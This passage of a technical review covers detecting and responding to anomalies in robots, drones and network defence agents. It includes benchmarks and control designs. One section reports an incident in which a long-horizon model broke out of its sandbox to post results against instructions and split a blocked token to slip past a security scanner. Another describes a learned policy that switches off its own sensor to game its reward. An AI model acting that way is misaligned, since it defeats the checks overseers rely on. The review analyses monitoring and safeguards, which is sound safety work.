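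Developers can also train against one detector and hold another back for testing, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Miao and colleagues reported in 2025 that few responses were outliers after training with the distance penalty. But they defined outliers by the same distance, so this would be expected whether or not the chatbot had improved. GPT-4's verdicts are a better check because the chatbot did not train on them, and GPT-4 favoured the responses produced after training with the penalty. But this evidence is indirect, because a chatbot can improve on average while its remaining failures become harder to detect. A direct test would train one chatbot with the penalty and another without it, have people label the failures of both, and compare how well the held-back detector finds them.

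The third option is to retrain the detector as the policy changes, but whether this works depends on the training data. RND's predictor keeps training on the agent's own observations, so the agent stops earning a bonus for anything it does often. This is ideal for exploration, but a penalty that worked the same way would soon stop applying to the robot's shuttling at the scanner. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by always treating the base policy's examples as normal. They estimate the divergence with a network that learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and they keep training it as the new policy changes. True reward improved in all four of their settings, which is encouraging for this kind of retraining. A classifier of known shortcuts is harder to retrain because people must first find examples that the current version misses.

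## Choosing what to do when an alarm sounds

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better action than the agent would have taken without it. The simplest approach is to choose the response before the agent goes into service. Designers have six main options, and each depends on something other than the detector:

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and continue | Someone who reads the log, and harm that develops slowly | An accident happens before anyone reads the log |
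| Slow down | A task that can wait | A slow vehicle blocks faster traffic |
| Switch to a fallback policy | A controller that works in the current conditions | The fault affects both controllers |
| Hand over to a person | Someone available who understands the situation | The person takes over too late |
| Stop | A safe state within reach | The agent stops in a dangerous place |
| Adapt to the new conditions | Good evidence that the change is harmless | The agent learns to treat a fault as normal |

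Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. For an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically, the most drastic safety measure is to turn off the pump. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that this can't counteract an excessive dose, so the pump has to stop before it delivers too much insulin.

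Adapting the model to new data can hide a gradual fault. Suppose a robot's brakes lose 1% of their power each day, and the robot retrains its dynamics model every night on that day's data. The prediction error then reflects only one day's wear, however weak the brakes have become. After 50 days they have about 60% of their original power, and the detector may never have raised an alarm. Keeping the original model as a fixed reference avoids this.

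A person needs time to take over from an agent. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with highly automated inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. A vessel moving at 5 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time. In another study it cites, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. An agent that hands over to a person therefore needs a safe way to behave until the person is ready.

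### When a response is worth its cost

The slipping-wheel decision was one case of a general rule. Suppose a response costs F whether or not the anomaly is real, and prevents all the harm. Continuing costs H if the anomaly is real and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that the anomaly is real, then:

expected cost of continuing = p × H

cost of responding = F

Responding to an alarm is better than carrying on when p, the probability that carrying on leads to an accident, is greater than F/H, where F is the number of points lost by responding and H is the number lost in an accident. If switching to a fallback policy loses 1 point through delay and an accident loses 50, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If handing over to a person loses 10 points, the threshold is 20%.

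In the earlier base-rate example, about 9% of the alarms were real. If the robot continues after such an alarm, it loses 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 points on average, which is more than it would lose with the fallback policy but less than with a handover. The robot should therefore switch to its fallback policy without calling anyone.

H is an average over all real anomalies, including harmless ones. If one real anomaly in five would cause a 50-point accident and the rest are harmless, H is 10 and the limit for the fallback rises to 10%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real then doesn't justify even the fallback.

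Few responses prevent all the harm. Suppose the fallback prevents only half of it, so that its expected penalty is 1 + 25p points, while the handover still prevents all of it for a fixed penalty of 10 points. The robot should continue when p is below 4%, use the fallback between 4% and 36%, and call a person above 36%. A designer can implement this with two alarm thresholds on the same detector. An anomaly score is not a probability, so operators have to estimate p by checking past alarms with similar scores, and the estimate will go out of date if faults become more or less common.

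Frequent false alarms also lead people to start ignoring alarms, which Müller and colleagues call alert fatigue. If tired operators still interrupt the robot but overlook half of the real faults, a handover prevents only half the harm, and its limit doubles from 20% to 40%. An automatic fallback for doubtful alarms helps, as does combining a run of alarms with the same cause into one message.

### Accurate alarms that are not worth acting on

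Even when most alarms are real, acting on them can do more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They saved the state of each attempt every few steps, then restored it and tried different responses from the same point. They ran 128,340 of these continuations.

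A robot can respond to an alarm by stopping the attempt, resetting the scene and starting again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. One of their two robot policies failed on 14% of attempts at a varied set of tasks. Every failure was a timeout after 220 steps, which costs about 0.23. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so a perfect detector that stopped it immediately would save only that 0.23. A false alarm costs about 1.2, because the robot has to reset and repeat a task it would have completed.

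One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from about five perfect detections. Even a detector that detected failures perfectly would be worth using only if it interrupted at most about 3% of successful attempts. For the other policy, the limit was between 2.0% and 2.4%.

Real monitors did worse because their alarms came late. One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for some time. With the first policy, it detected 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133, so each detection saved about 0.09. Resets would have been worthwhile only if its false-positive rate were below 1.0%, and it was 7.3%. Although about two-thirds of its alarms were real, acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them. In the warehouse example, acting on an alarm with a 9% chance of being real was worthwhile because slowing down does little harm compared with an accident, whereas here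 a reset does a lot of harm compared with the delay it avoids.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose alarm thresholds to minimise the total cost. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data.

A gentler, scripted recovery helped the first policy. The arm pauses, lowers and releases the object if necessary, and backs away before the policy resumes. Only 14 of the policy's 66 failures included a saved point from which simply continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. With the scripted recovery, 33 did. For a deliberately weakened policy, the same script reduced the number from 50 to 43 out of 51. Using the script instead of a reset cut the extra penalty from acting on alarms to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with a reset, though no monitor was clearly better than never intervening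 in the two main tests.

These results depend heavily on the low cost of failure. Every failure in the simulation was a timeout, and the researchers chose the costs instead of measuring them. A robot that could injure someone would have a much higher H, which would make many more false alarms acceptable.

### Switching to a checked controller

A fallback policy has to work in situations where the main policy may not. The simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. A decision module switches to the verified controller if the main one's next action would lead to a state from which the verified controller can't guarantee safety. Phan and colleagues adapted this design to neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

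One of their examples is a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a maximum braking rate of 1.6 metres per second squared. Its braking distance from top speed is:

v² / (2a) = 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres

The rover must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. When the rover is at top speed, the checked controller therefore has to take over while the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The decision module simulates each action the network proposes. If the action would leave too little room, the checked controller brakes, turns the rover to a safe heading and drives on.

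If the network regained control as soon as the obstacle was 0.41 metres away, it might drive straight back towards it, and the two controllers could keep alternating. Phan and colleagues therefore return control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which ensures that no switch is needed for at least the next four steps. For the artificial pancreas, they simulate the network's next ten steps and return control only if none of them would trigger a switch. In the original simplex design, the main controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it.

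While the checked controller drives, the network keeps proposing actions that the rover doesn't carry out. It trains on the simulated results of these actions, with a large penalty for unsafe ones. After about 71,000 updates, the network proposed an unsafe action in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. Adapting this way is safer because a checked controller drives the rover during training and the definition of "unsafe" stays the same.

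The simplex design uses a model of the machine instead of an anomaly score, so it can prevent a dangerous action even in a familiar situation. But its guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the rover's brakes had 40% of their assumed power, it would need 0.5 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle 0.41 metres away. A detector that compares predicted and actual braking could reveal the problem in time, so it makes sense to use one alongside the simplex design. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

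Later versions relax other requirements. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup controller during operation instead of verifying it in advance, so the backup can itself be a neural network. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that, in tests on a simulated local power grid, its version switches to the backup only shortly before a safety violation becomes unavoidable. This keeps the better controller running longer but leaves less room for errors in the model.

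### Preparing a response before it is needed

Some alarms need interpretation. A drone that sees an unfamiliar object on the ground may be able to land safely beside it but not on it. A large language model can often judge such cases, but it may take several seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision it is meant to prevent.

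Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP to deal with this delay. It works as follows:

1. An object detector describes the camera image in words, and a small language model converts the description into a vector. The system raises an alarm if the vector is unlike those from normal operation.
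2. A large language model then decides whether the drone can continue or should use one of its prepared responses, such as landing in a nearby field.
3. While the drone waits for the answer, a planner keeps a feasible route to each prepared landing site. These routes are identical for as long as the language model may need, so the drone can start flying without ruling any of them out. It usually slows down in the process.

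On a computer suitable for a drone, the average times were:

| Component | Time |
|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.025 seconds |
| Small language model used for the alarm | 0.028 seconds |
| Route planner | 0.023 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, queried over a network | 3.10 seconds |
| GPT-4, queried over a network | 18.88 seconds |

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing site that the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallback routes but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a route only after detecting the danger reached it in 15%. This is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but it doesn't show that the language model chose the right site. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

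The simulation also allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer, less than either large model took on average in the hardware measurements. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. The guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the time the planner allows. A real drone would have to plan for a longer wait, perhaps by hovering.

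*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a successor that queries large models during normal flight, before any alarm. The models propose landing sites and list possible dangers, taking roughly 4 to 16 seconds per query. After an alarm, the system needs 0.011 seconds for a safety check and an average of 1.28 seconds to plan a route. In simulation, it produced safe plans more often than a planner based on AESOP, which doesn't avoid hazards such as a burning roof on the way to its fallback site. However, the stored landing sites can go out of date if people walk onto a roof that was empty a minute earlier.

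The safety check also depends on the model that converts descriptions into vectors. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best of three such models had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes) of 0.90, while the others had 0.73 and 0.66. A different model was best for boats and for road vehicles, so a designer would have to test several.

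Christensen and colleagues applied the approach to boats that a person supervises from shore. After an alert, a model that can interpret images chooses one of several short, pre-approved manoeuvres or keeps the boat in place, and the operator can override it at any time with a joystick. Models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones, which leaves time to act before a typical takeover. The team tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes and ran the full system on the water. These tests show that the system can operate, but 40 scenes are too few to estimate how often it would fail in rare emergencies.

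### OpenAI's pause and limited return

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access to the whole system and later restored it with a new monitor.

In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another incident, a security scanner blocked an authentication token that the model was using to look for other systems' private solutions.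 The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a monitor that checks single actions may miss the problem. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

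Pausing one session is far less disruptive than withdrawing the model from everyone, so the cost rule justifies it at a much lower probability of real trouble. But pausing depends on the user examining the alarm properly. Someone waiting for a result may be inclined to press "continue", especially after several false alarms. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

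OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It also observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account.

The account is good evidence that a developer can pause a model, learn from specific failures and return it to limited use, but much weaker evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI doesn't report the number of sessions, the detection rate or the false-positive rate. The replay used tasks with known failures, so it can't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work or how well the monitor would detect a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls before restoring access, so any improvement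 in daily use could come from any of these changes.

OpenAI assigned the severity ratings itself, and at least one is debatable. In a case that the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so it did no harm, but a monitor that misses such a command could also miss one that runs successfully.

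## Learning the response to anomalies by reinforcement learning

Under the cost rule in the previous section, an operator makes a single decision about each alarm, responding if a real anomaly is probable enough and otherwise carrying on. Often the operator can also wait for more evidence. Someone who suspects an intruder in a computer network can wait half a minute, although a real intruder will use that time to do damage. Responses can also take several minutes to work, and they may change which alerts arrive afterwards. Reinforcement learning can find a policy for the whole sequence of decisions when that policy is too complicated to work out by hand.

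### What waiting is worth

Suppose the probability of an intrusion is 1% before any alert arrives. A certain alert pattern appears in 60% of half-minute periods during an intrusion and in 5% of normal periods. After one such alert, the belief that an intrusion is under way is:

(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 11%

A second alert in the next period raises it further:

(0.108 × 0.60) / (0.108 × 0.60 + 0.892 × 0.05) = 59%

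A quiet period after the first alert would instead lower the belief to 5%.

This calculation assumes that no intrusion starts or ends between the two periods and the alerts are independent given the true condition. If a single misconfigured backup job caused both alerts, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 11%.

Now suppose that disconnecting the server costs 10 points in lost service. An intrusion that nobody stops costs 100 points, 5 of them in the next period. After the first alert, the operator has these choices:

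| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the server now | 10.0 |
| Never disconnect it | 10.8 |
| Wait one period and disconnect only if a second alert arrives | 5.7 |

The fixed rule sets the limit at 10/100, or 10%, so at a belief of 11% it would disconnect the server immediately. The expected loss from waiting is little more than half as large, because 89% of the time no second alert arrives and the server stays connected. Disconnecting now would be better only if more than about 70 of the 100 points of damage occurred in the next period alone.

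### Response as a partially observed problem

A real operator can wait more than once, has several possible responses and doesn't know the exact alert rates. A POMDP can represent all of this. For intrusion response, its parts are:

- **Hidden state:** whether an intrusion is under way, or in a larger model, which machines the attacker controls.
- **Observations:** alerts, login attempts and other logged events.
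- **Actions:** waiting, investigating, or a response such as blocking traffic or reinstalling a machine.
- **Transitions:** the chance that an intrusion starts, spreads or ends after each action.
- **Reward:** points for keeping the service running, minus the damage from the intrusion.

If an intrusion can start in any period with probability p, the belief update has two steps. The belief b first rises to b + (1 − b)p, and Bayes' rule then adjusts it for the new alerts. In the example above, with p = 1%, the belief after the second alert is 61% instead of 59%.

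The same model fits the network-repair and error-recovery programs of the 2000s, in which the hidden state was a fault. Exact methods can solve small POMDPs, but they become impractical as the number of states and observations grows. Reinforcement learning instead runs many simulated episodes and adjusts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

### Intrusion response as optimal stopping

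In an optimal stopping problem, the only decision is when to act. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, applied this idea to intrusions. Later the same year, in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, they gave the defender several actions to take in a fixed order. Each action counts as one "stop":

1. Revoke all user certificates, which recovers accounts the attacker has taken over.
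2. Block internet addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged.
3. Block all traffic at the gateway, which shuts out the attacker and the customers alike.

In their model, an intrusion starts in any half-minute step with a probability of 1%. The defender sees the number of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts in each step. If one stop is enough to end the attack, the rewards are:

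| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +1 | −9 |
| Stop | 0 | +12.5 |

If only the immediate rewards mattered, stopping would be better when 12.5b is greater than 1 − 10b, which means when the belief b exceeds 4.4%. But the last stop also ends the episode. If no intrusion has started yet, the defender loses about 100 further points of service on average, because the next intrusion is typically 100 steps away. The best threshold is therefore much higher than 4.4%.

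#### When a threshold is optimal

Hammar and Stadler prove that with one stop, some optimal policy has the form "stop when the belief reaches α". The expected reward for stopping is linear in the belief, and the best expected reward for continuing is convex, so stopping is optimal on a single interval of beliefs. When an intrusion is certain, waiting only adds damage, so that interval runs from α to 1.

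With several stops, the proof needs an extra condition on the alerts, called total positivity of order 2 (TP2). Roughly, it requires that more alerts always be at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as fewer alerts. The condition would fail if attackers often switched off the logging, because having no alerts could then be more suspicious than having a few.

If the condition holds, an optimal policy has one threshold for each stop, and the thresholds never fall from one stop to the next. For example, the defender might revoke certificates at a belief of 40% but block the gateway only at 90%. This makes sense because only the last stop ends the service.

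#### How the thresholds are learned

Hammar and Stadler's algorithm, T-SPSA, searches only among threshold policies. In each round, it randomly chooses to raise or lower each threshold by a small amount and runs an episode. It then makes the opposite changes to the original thresholds and runs another. The two returns, J₊ and J₋, determine the update:

change in a threshold = a × (J₊ − J₋) / (2cΔ)

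Here a sets the step size, c is the size of the trial change, and Δ is +1 for a threshold that was higher in the first episode and −1 for one that was lower.

Suppose the current thresholds are 0.40 and 0.70. The pair (0.45, 0.65) scores 80 points in one episode and (0.35, 0.75) scores 70 in another, so the algorithm raises the first threshold and lowers the second. One comparison is weak evidence, since an attack may have started later in one of the episodes, but the errors tend to cancel over thousands of rounds. Each round needs only two episodes, however many thresholds there are. The algorithm can settle on a local optimum, so Hammar and Stadler run it from several starting points.

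#### Results in simulation and emulation

Hammar and Stadler built an emulated network of 31 components to find out how often alerts occur. The network ran real servers, real attack software and an intrusion detection system. They recorded 21,000 half-minute steps, about a week of activity, and used the measurements to drive a much faster simulator. They trained the policies in the simulator and then tested them in the emulation. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which reprints the work, calls the emulation a "digital twin".

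There were three scripted attackers. The novice guessed passwords and scanned the network noisily, and one stop defeated it. The experienced attacker took two stops to defeat and the expert took three, and both caused alert counts that mostly overlapped with those of normal operation.

The learned policies almost always prevented the intrusion against all three attackers. They seldom stopped before it began, though they did so more often against the two quieter attackers. Their rewards came close to those of an ideal defender who knows exactly when the intrusion starts. T-SPSA and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, both found good policies within an hour of training, and T-SPSA was faster. A leading exact method didn't converge in the time allowed.

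The policies did slightly worse in the emulation than in the simulator. The simulator's alert rates came from the same emulation, so the test shows that the simulator matches the emulation well, but it doesn't show that either matches a company's network. Each evaluation also used only 5 emulated episodes, compared with 500 simulated ones.

Hammar and Stadler gave the defender a further advantage by training a separate policy for each attacker, with the right number of stops built in. A real operator doesn't know in advance whether the intruder is a novice or an expert. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that their work is also limited because the attackers never adapt and the policy learns when to act but not which action to take.

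### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE challenges are public competitions to defend a simulated network, in which the policy has to choose its actions. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two involved a single defender for a small office network, and the third involved a team of defenders for a network of drones. All of them use a simulator called CybORG.

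*Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the early scoring. Each defender faced three scripted attackers, one of which did nothing, in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps. The organisers supplied four baselines: a PPO agent, a rule that only restored machines, an agent that acted at random and one that did nothing. The PPO agent was clearly the best of the four. The winner of the first challenge trained one PPO policy against each of the two active attackers and a third policy to choose between them.

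*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning entry lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against one active attacker and 4.58 against the other. Each step with the operational server compromised loses 10 points, so the paper concludes that, on average, the attackers never compromised it. The averages don't quite prove this, because compromising the server for ten steps in 5% of the episodes would have added only 5 points to the average loss.

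#### The fourth challenge

CAGE 4 is much larger, with five defending agents protecting four network zones for 500 steps against a scripted attacker. According to *ACDZero* (2026), the simulator generates a new layout for every episode, with 5 to 15 machines in each part of the network. Simulated staff cause false alerts. The defenders lose points when staff can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts an important system.

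Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the challenge and reran its two main reference defenders. KEEP uses a neural network designed for graphs, and H-MARL Expert divides its decisions between a higher and a lower level. The changed attacker in the last column gains full control of machines faster and disrupts them more often. Scores closer to zero are better:

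| Defender | Published score | Score in the audit | Score against a changed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | −6,592.7 | – |
| KEEP | −193.7 | −191.3 | −1,115.7 |
| *ACDZero* | −150.0 | – | – |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.5 | −131.3 | −842.8 |
| Leader of the 2024 competition | −113.8 | – | – |

Both reference defenders are far better than no defence, and the audit closely reproduced their published scores. A newer system, HC-MARL, has a published score of −131.6, but it uses seven defending agents instead of five, so its score isn't comparable.

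Small score differences in the table mean little, because KEEP chooses its actions partly at random and its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points. The top two entries in the 2024 competition were less than 5 points apart. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always choose its most probable action, its score fell from −187 to −552 on the same episodes, so papers need to report how the agent chose its actions along with its score.

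A defender also loses one point each time it orders a "Restore", which reinstalls a machine, although the challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty. KEEP orders about 77 Restores per episode, which account for 41% of its loss. Fewer than half of the Restores it completes are on machines that the attacker holds. H-MARL Expert orders about 37 per episode, and the difference in Restore penalties accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders on matched episodes.

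A Restore takes five steps. The simulator ignores any new order to an agent that is still busy, but it still deducts points if that order is another Restore. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving it an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check for H-MARL Expert, its score dropped from −136 to −282, although it carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes and the network was no less safe.

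A language-model defender built by Castro and colleagues also gave orders to busy agents. Rice and colleagues point out that in about a fifth of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode, it ordered an analysis while still setting up a decoy. Its instructions had left out the option to do nothing, to keep it active.

Slow actions make training harder too, because the algorithm has to work out which decision earned each reward. The standard method credits all rewards received during an action to the decision that started it. KEEP's training program credits them to the agent's next decision instead. Rice and colleagues didn't test how much harm this does, but they found that results vary a lot between training runs. Three runs with the same settings ended with average scores of −317, −219 and −190.

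### Recovery policies for robots

A robot about to hit something can't wait for more evidence. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains two policies for such cases. The task policy tries to complete the task, and the recovery policy takes over when the next action looks too dangerous. Both the recovery policy and the test for danger are learned, unlike the checked controllers in the previous section.

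The test uses a "safety critic", a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, such as a collision:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is already a violation and 0 otherwise. The discount γ makes distant dangers count for less. With γ = 0.8, a collision that is certain to happen in three steps has a value of 0.51, and one that is certain to happen in ten steps has 0.11. If the threshold is 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps before the collision.

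The method works as follows:

1. People collect examples of violations under supervision, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.
2. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on these examples before the robot starts its task.
3. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If its Q value is above the threshold, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead.
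4. The training record for the task policy pairs the action it proposed with what actually happened.
5. All three networks keep learning from new experience.

Step 4 is necessary because the task policy would otherwise never learn the results of its own proposals. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that its proposal moved the robot backwards and wasted time. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task. However, the task policy may come to rely on the recovery policy, so running it later without that policy would be risky.

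In six simulated environments, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods, which train a single policy for both safety and the task. They divided each method's number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. On a real surgical robot arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about 3 times higher, though this test had only three runs per method.

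A ratio may not show how much damage a robot does. A robot with 30 successes and 2 violations has a ratio of 10.3, and one with 300 successes and 28 violations has a ratio of 10.4. If each violation breaks an expensive arm, the second robot is much worse. Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the separate counts for the object-moving task, though, and there the better version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

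In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the robot failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the same signal could be used to call a person instead.

#### Control after a fault

Recovery RL assumes that the robot itself is working properly. After a fault, the same action has a different effect, so a safety critic trained on a robot without faults may be wrong. For the rover in the previous section, such a critic could rate a state as safe when weak brakes had already made a collision unavoidable.

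The critic could learn about the weak brakes from new experience, but only after the rover has had some collisions. A safer approach is to train the recovery policy on many simulated faults before deployment, with the detector's belief about each fault as an input. The policy can then learn to slow down when the brakes might be weak, or to test them by tapping them in an open space. This depends on the detector distinguishing faults that need different responses. For example, if it mistakes weak brakes for a slippery floor, the rover may keep going after leaving the supposed slippery patch.

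### How learned responses fail

#### The simulator differs from the real system

Policies learn whatever works in the simulator, including habits that depend on the simulated attackers behaving in a particular way. When Rice and colleagues changed the attacker's behavior but not its available actions, KEEP and H-MARL Expert both lost about six times as many points.

Training against more attackers is not a reliable remedy. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against the changed attacker in three runs. Its average score improved by 26 to 109 points, less than a tenth of the loss. Against a milder version of the attacker, two of three runs made the policy worse. A developer should therefore train several times and test every result against attackers not used in training.

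A copy of a network that runs real software is a stronger test of a trained defender than another simulation. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trains a defender in a simulator and evaluates it on a target network that also contains ordinary users. It notes that most of the work it found using such simulators included no tests outside them, often because the simulators are too abstract for the policy to transfer. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) examines whether a policy can transfer from one simulator to another, as well as to a real network. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) points out that even in an exact copy of a network, the attacks may be unrealistic.

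#### The detector changes after training

If a software update raises the false-alert rate in the first example from 5% to 20% of normal periods, the true probability of an intrusion after two alerts is only 8%. A policy that still uses the old rate calculates 59% and may disconnect a healthy server. Operators can reduce this risk by regularly re-estimating the alert rates, as long as they keep the old estimates as a fixed reference.

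The response itself can also change the alerts. When a defender revokes everyone's certificates, staff will probably have to log in again, and some will mistype their passwords. Hammar and Stadler's model treats login attempts as evidence of an intrusion, and assumes that they depend on whether there is an intrusion but not on what the defender has just done. A policy based on this model could therefore treat the effects of its first response as further signs of an attack and block the gateway. Measuring the alerts separately after each kind of response would fix this.

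#### The reward favours silence

In a simulator, the designers can calculate the reward from the true state of the network. Hammar and Stadler note that this is impossible in a real network, where the true state is hidden. A system that keeps learning after deployment therefore needs a proxy, and the number of alerts is tempting because it is easy to count.

Suppose the policy loses 1 point for each alert and 10 points for reinstalling a machine. If an infected machine causes 20 alerts before somebody deals with it, reinstalling it saves 10 points. But if the policy can turn off the machine's sensor and lose only 1 point, it saves 19 points and the machine stays infected.

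Designers can prevent this trick by not letting the policy change its own detector. They can also base the reward on independent checks of whether the service works and the machine is clean. The penalties for different responses need the same care. If reinstalling a machine is penalized too heavily compared with an infection, the policy will learn to leave infections alone, even without changing the detector.

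#### Exploration causes damage

Trying out responses to learn a policy can do damage. The simplest solution is to explore in a simulator or, as in the earlier work on error recovery, to learn from logs of past repairs.

Some exploration on the real machine may still be unavoidable, and Recovery RL makes it safer by first teaching the robot about danger from recorded violations. In the object-moving task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Skipping this initial training did much more harm than stopping the later updates. However, violations have to happen before they can be recorded, so the method is better suited to a robot that can bump into a soft obstacle than to a power station.

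### Comparison with hand-written rules

Many companies already automate their first response to an attack with "playbooks", which isolate or reinstall a machine when a known warning sign appears. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. For a learned policy to be worth the extra complexity, it has to do better than such rules. Several studies have tested this:

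| Study | Hand-written rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hammar and Stadler | Stop at any alert | The learned policy was much better |
| Hammar and Stadler | Let the intrusion detection system Snort drop suspicious traffic | The learned policy was much better |
| Hammar and Stadler | Stop when the belief reaches 75% | The learned policy was better in simulation |
| *Beyond CAGE* | Only restore machines | The learned policy was much better |
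| *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* | Heuristic policies | The learned policies were better and coped better with missed alerts |
| Rice and colleagues | Overrule KEEP to restore any machine known to be compromised | No clear difference from KEEP alone against the usual attacker |
| Rice and colleagues | Restore any machine known to be compromised, without KEEP | The rule was much better than KEEP and H-MARL Expert against the changed attacker |

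Some of these rules are easy to beat. For example, stopping at any alert is a poor policy on a network where alerts are common. The Snort comparison depends on Hammar and Stadler's arbitrary choice to count every 100 dropped packets as one defensive action.

Hammar and Stadler's 75% rule is a fairer baseline because it comes from an established method for detecting sudden changes and they tuned its threshold before the comparison. The learned policy's main advantage was that it could use a different threshold for each action. An engineer could add separate thresholds to the rule by hand, so the result is stronger evidence for using several thresholds than for learning them.

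The rules in the last two rows have an unfair advantage because they use the simulator's true record of which machines the attacker holds, but they help show why the learned defenders lose points. Against the changed attacker, the reported results imply a score of about −275 for the rule on its own, compared with −1,116 for KEEP and −843 for H-MARL Expert. The rule only reinstalls compromised machines, so most of the learned defenders' extra loss probably comes from not knowing which machines are compromised. Better detection might therefore help them more than choosing responses better.

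## Training anomaly detectors by reinforcement learning

If poor detection harms a defender more than a poor choice of response does, reinforcement learning might be more useful for building the detector than for choosing the response. Researchers have tried it on three tasks: labelling a record as normal or anomalous, choosing which record or sensor to check next, and inferring the goal behind observed behaviour. It suits choosing what to check because each result changes what the agent knows when it chooses again. In labelling, by contrast, the agent's label has no effect on the next record unless the designers build in such an effect.

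### Learning to label records

A bank may have a few confirmed frauds and a huge number of transactions that nobody has checked. Pang and Shen (2021), in *Toward Deep Supervised Anomaly Detection*, designed a detector called DPLAN for this situation. It should recognise more anomalies of the confirmed kind and also find kinds that nobody has labelled. Training works as follows:

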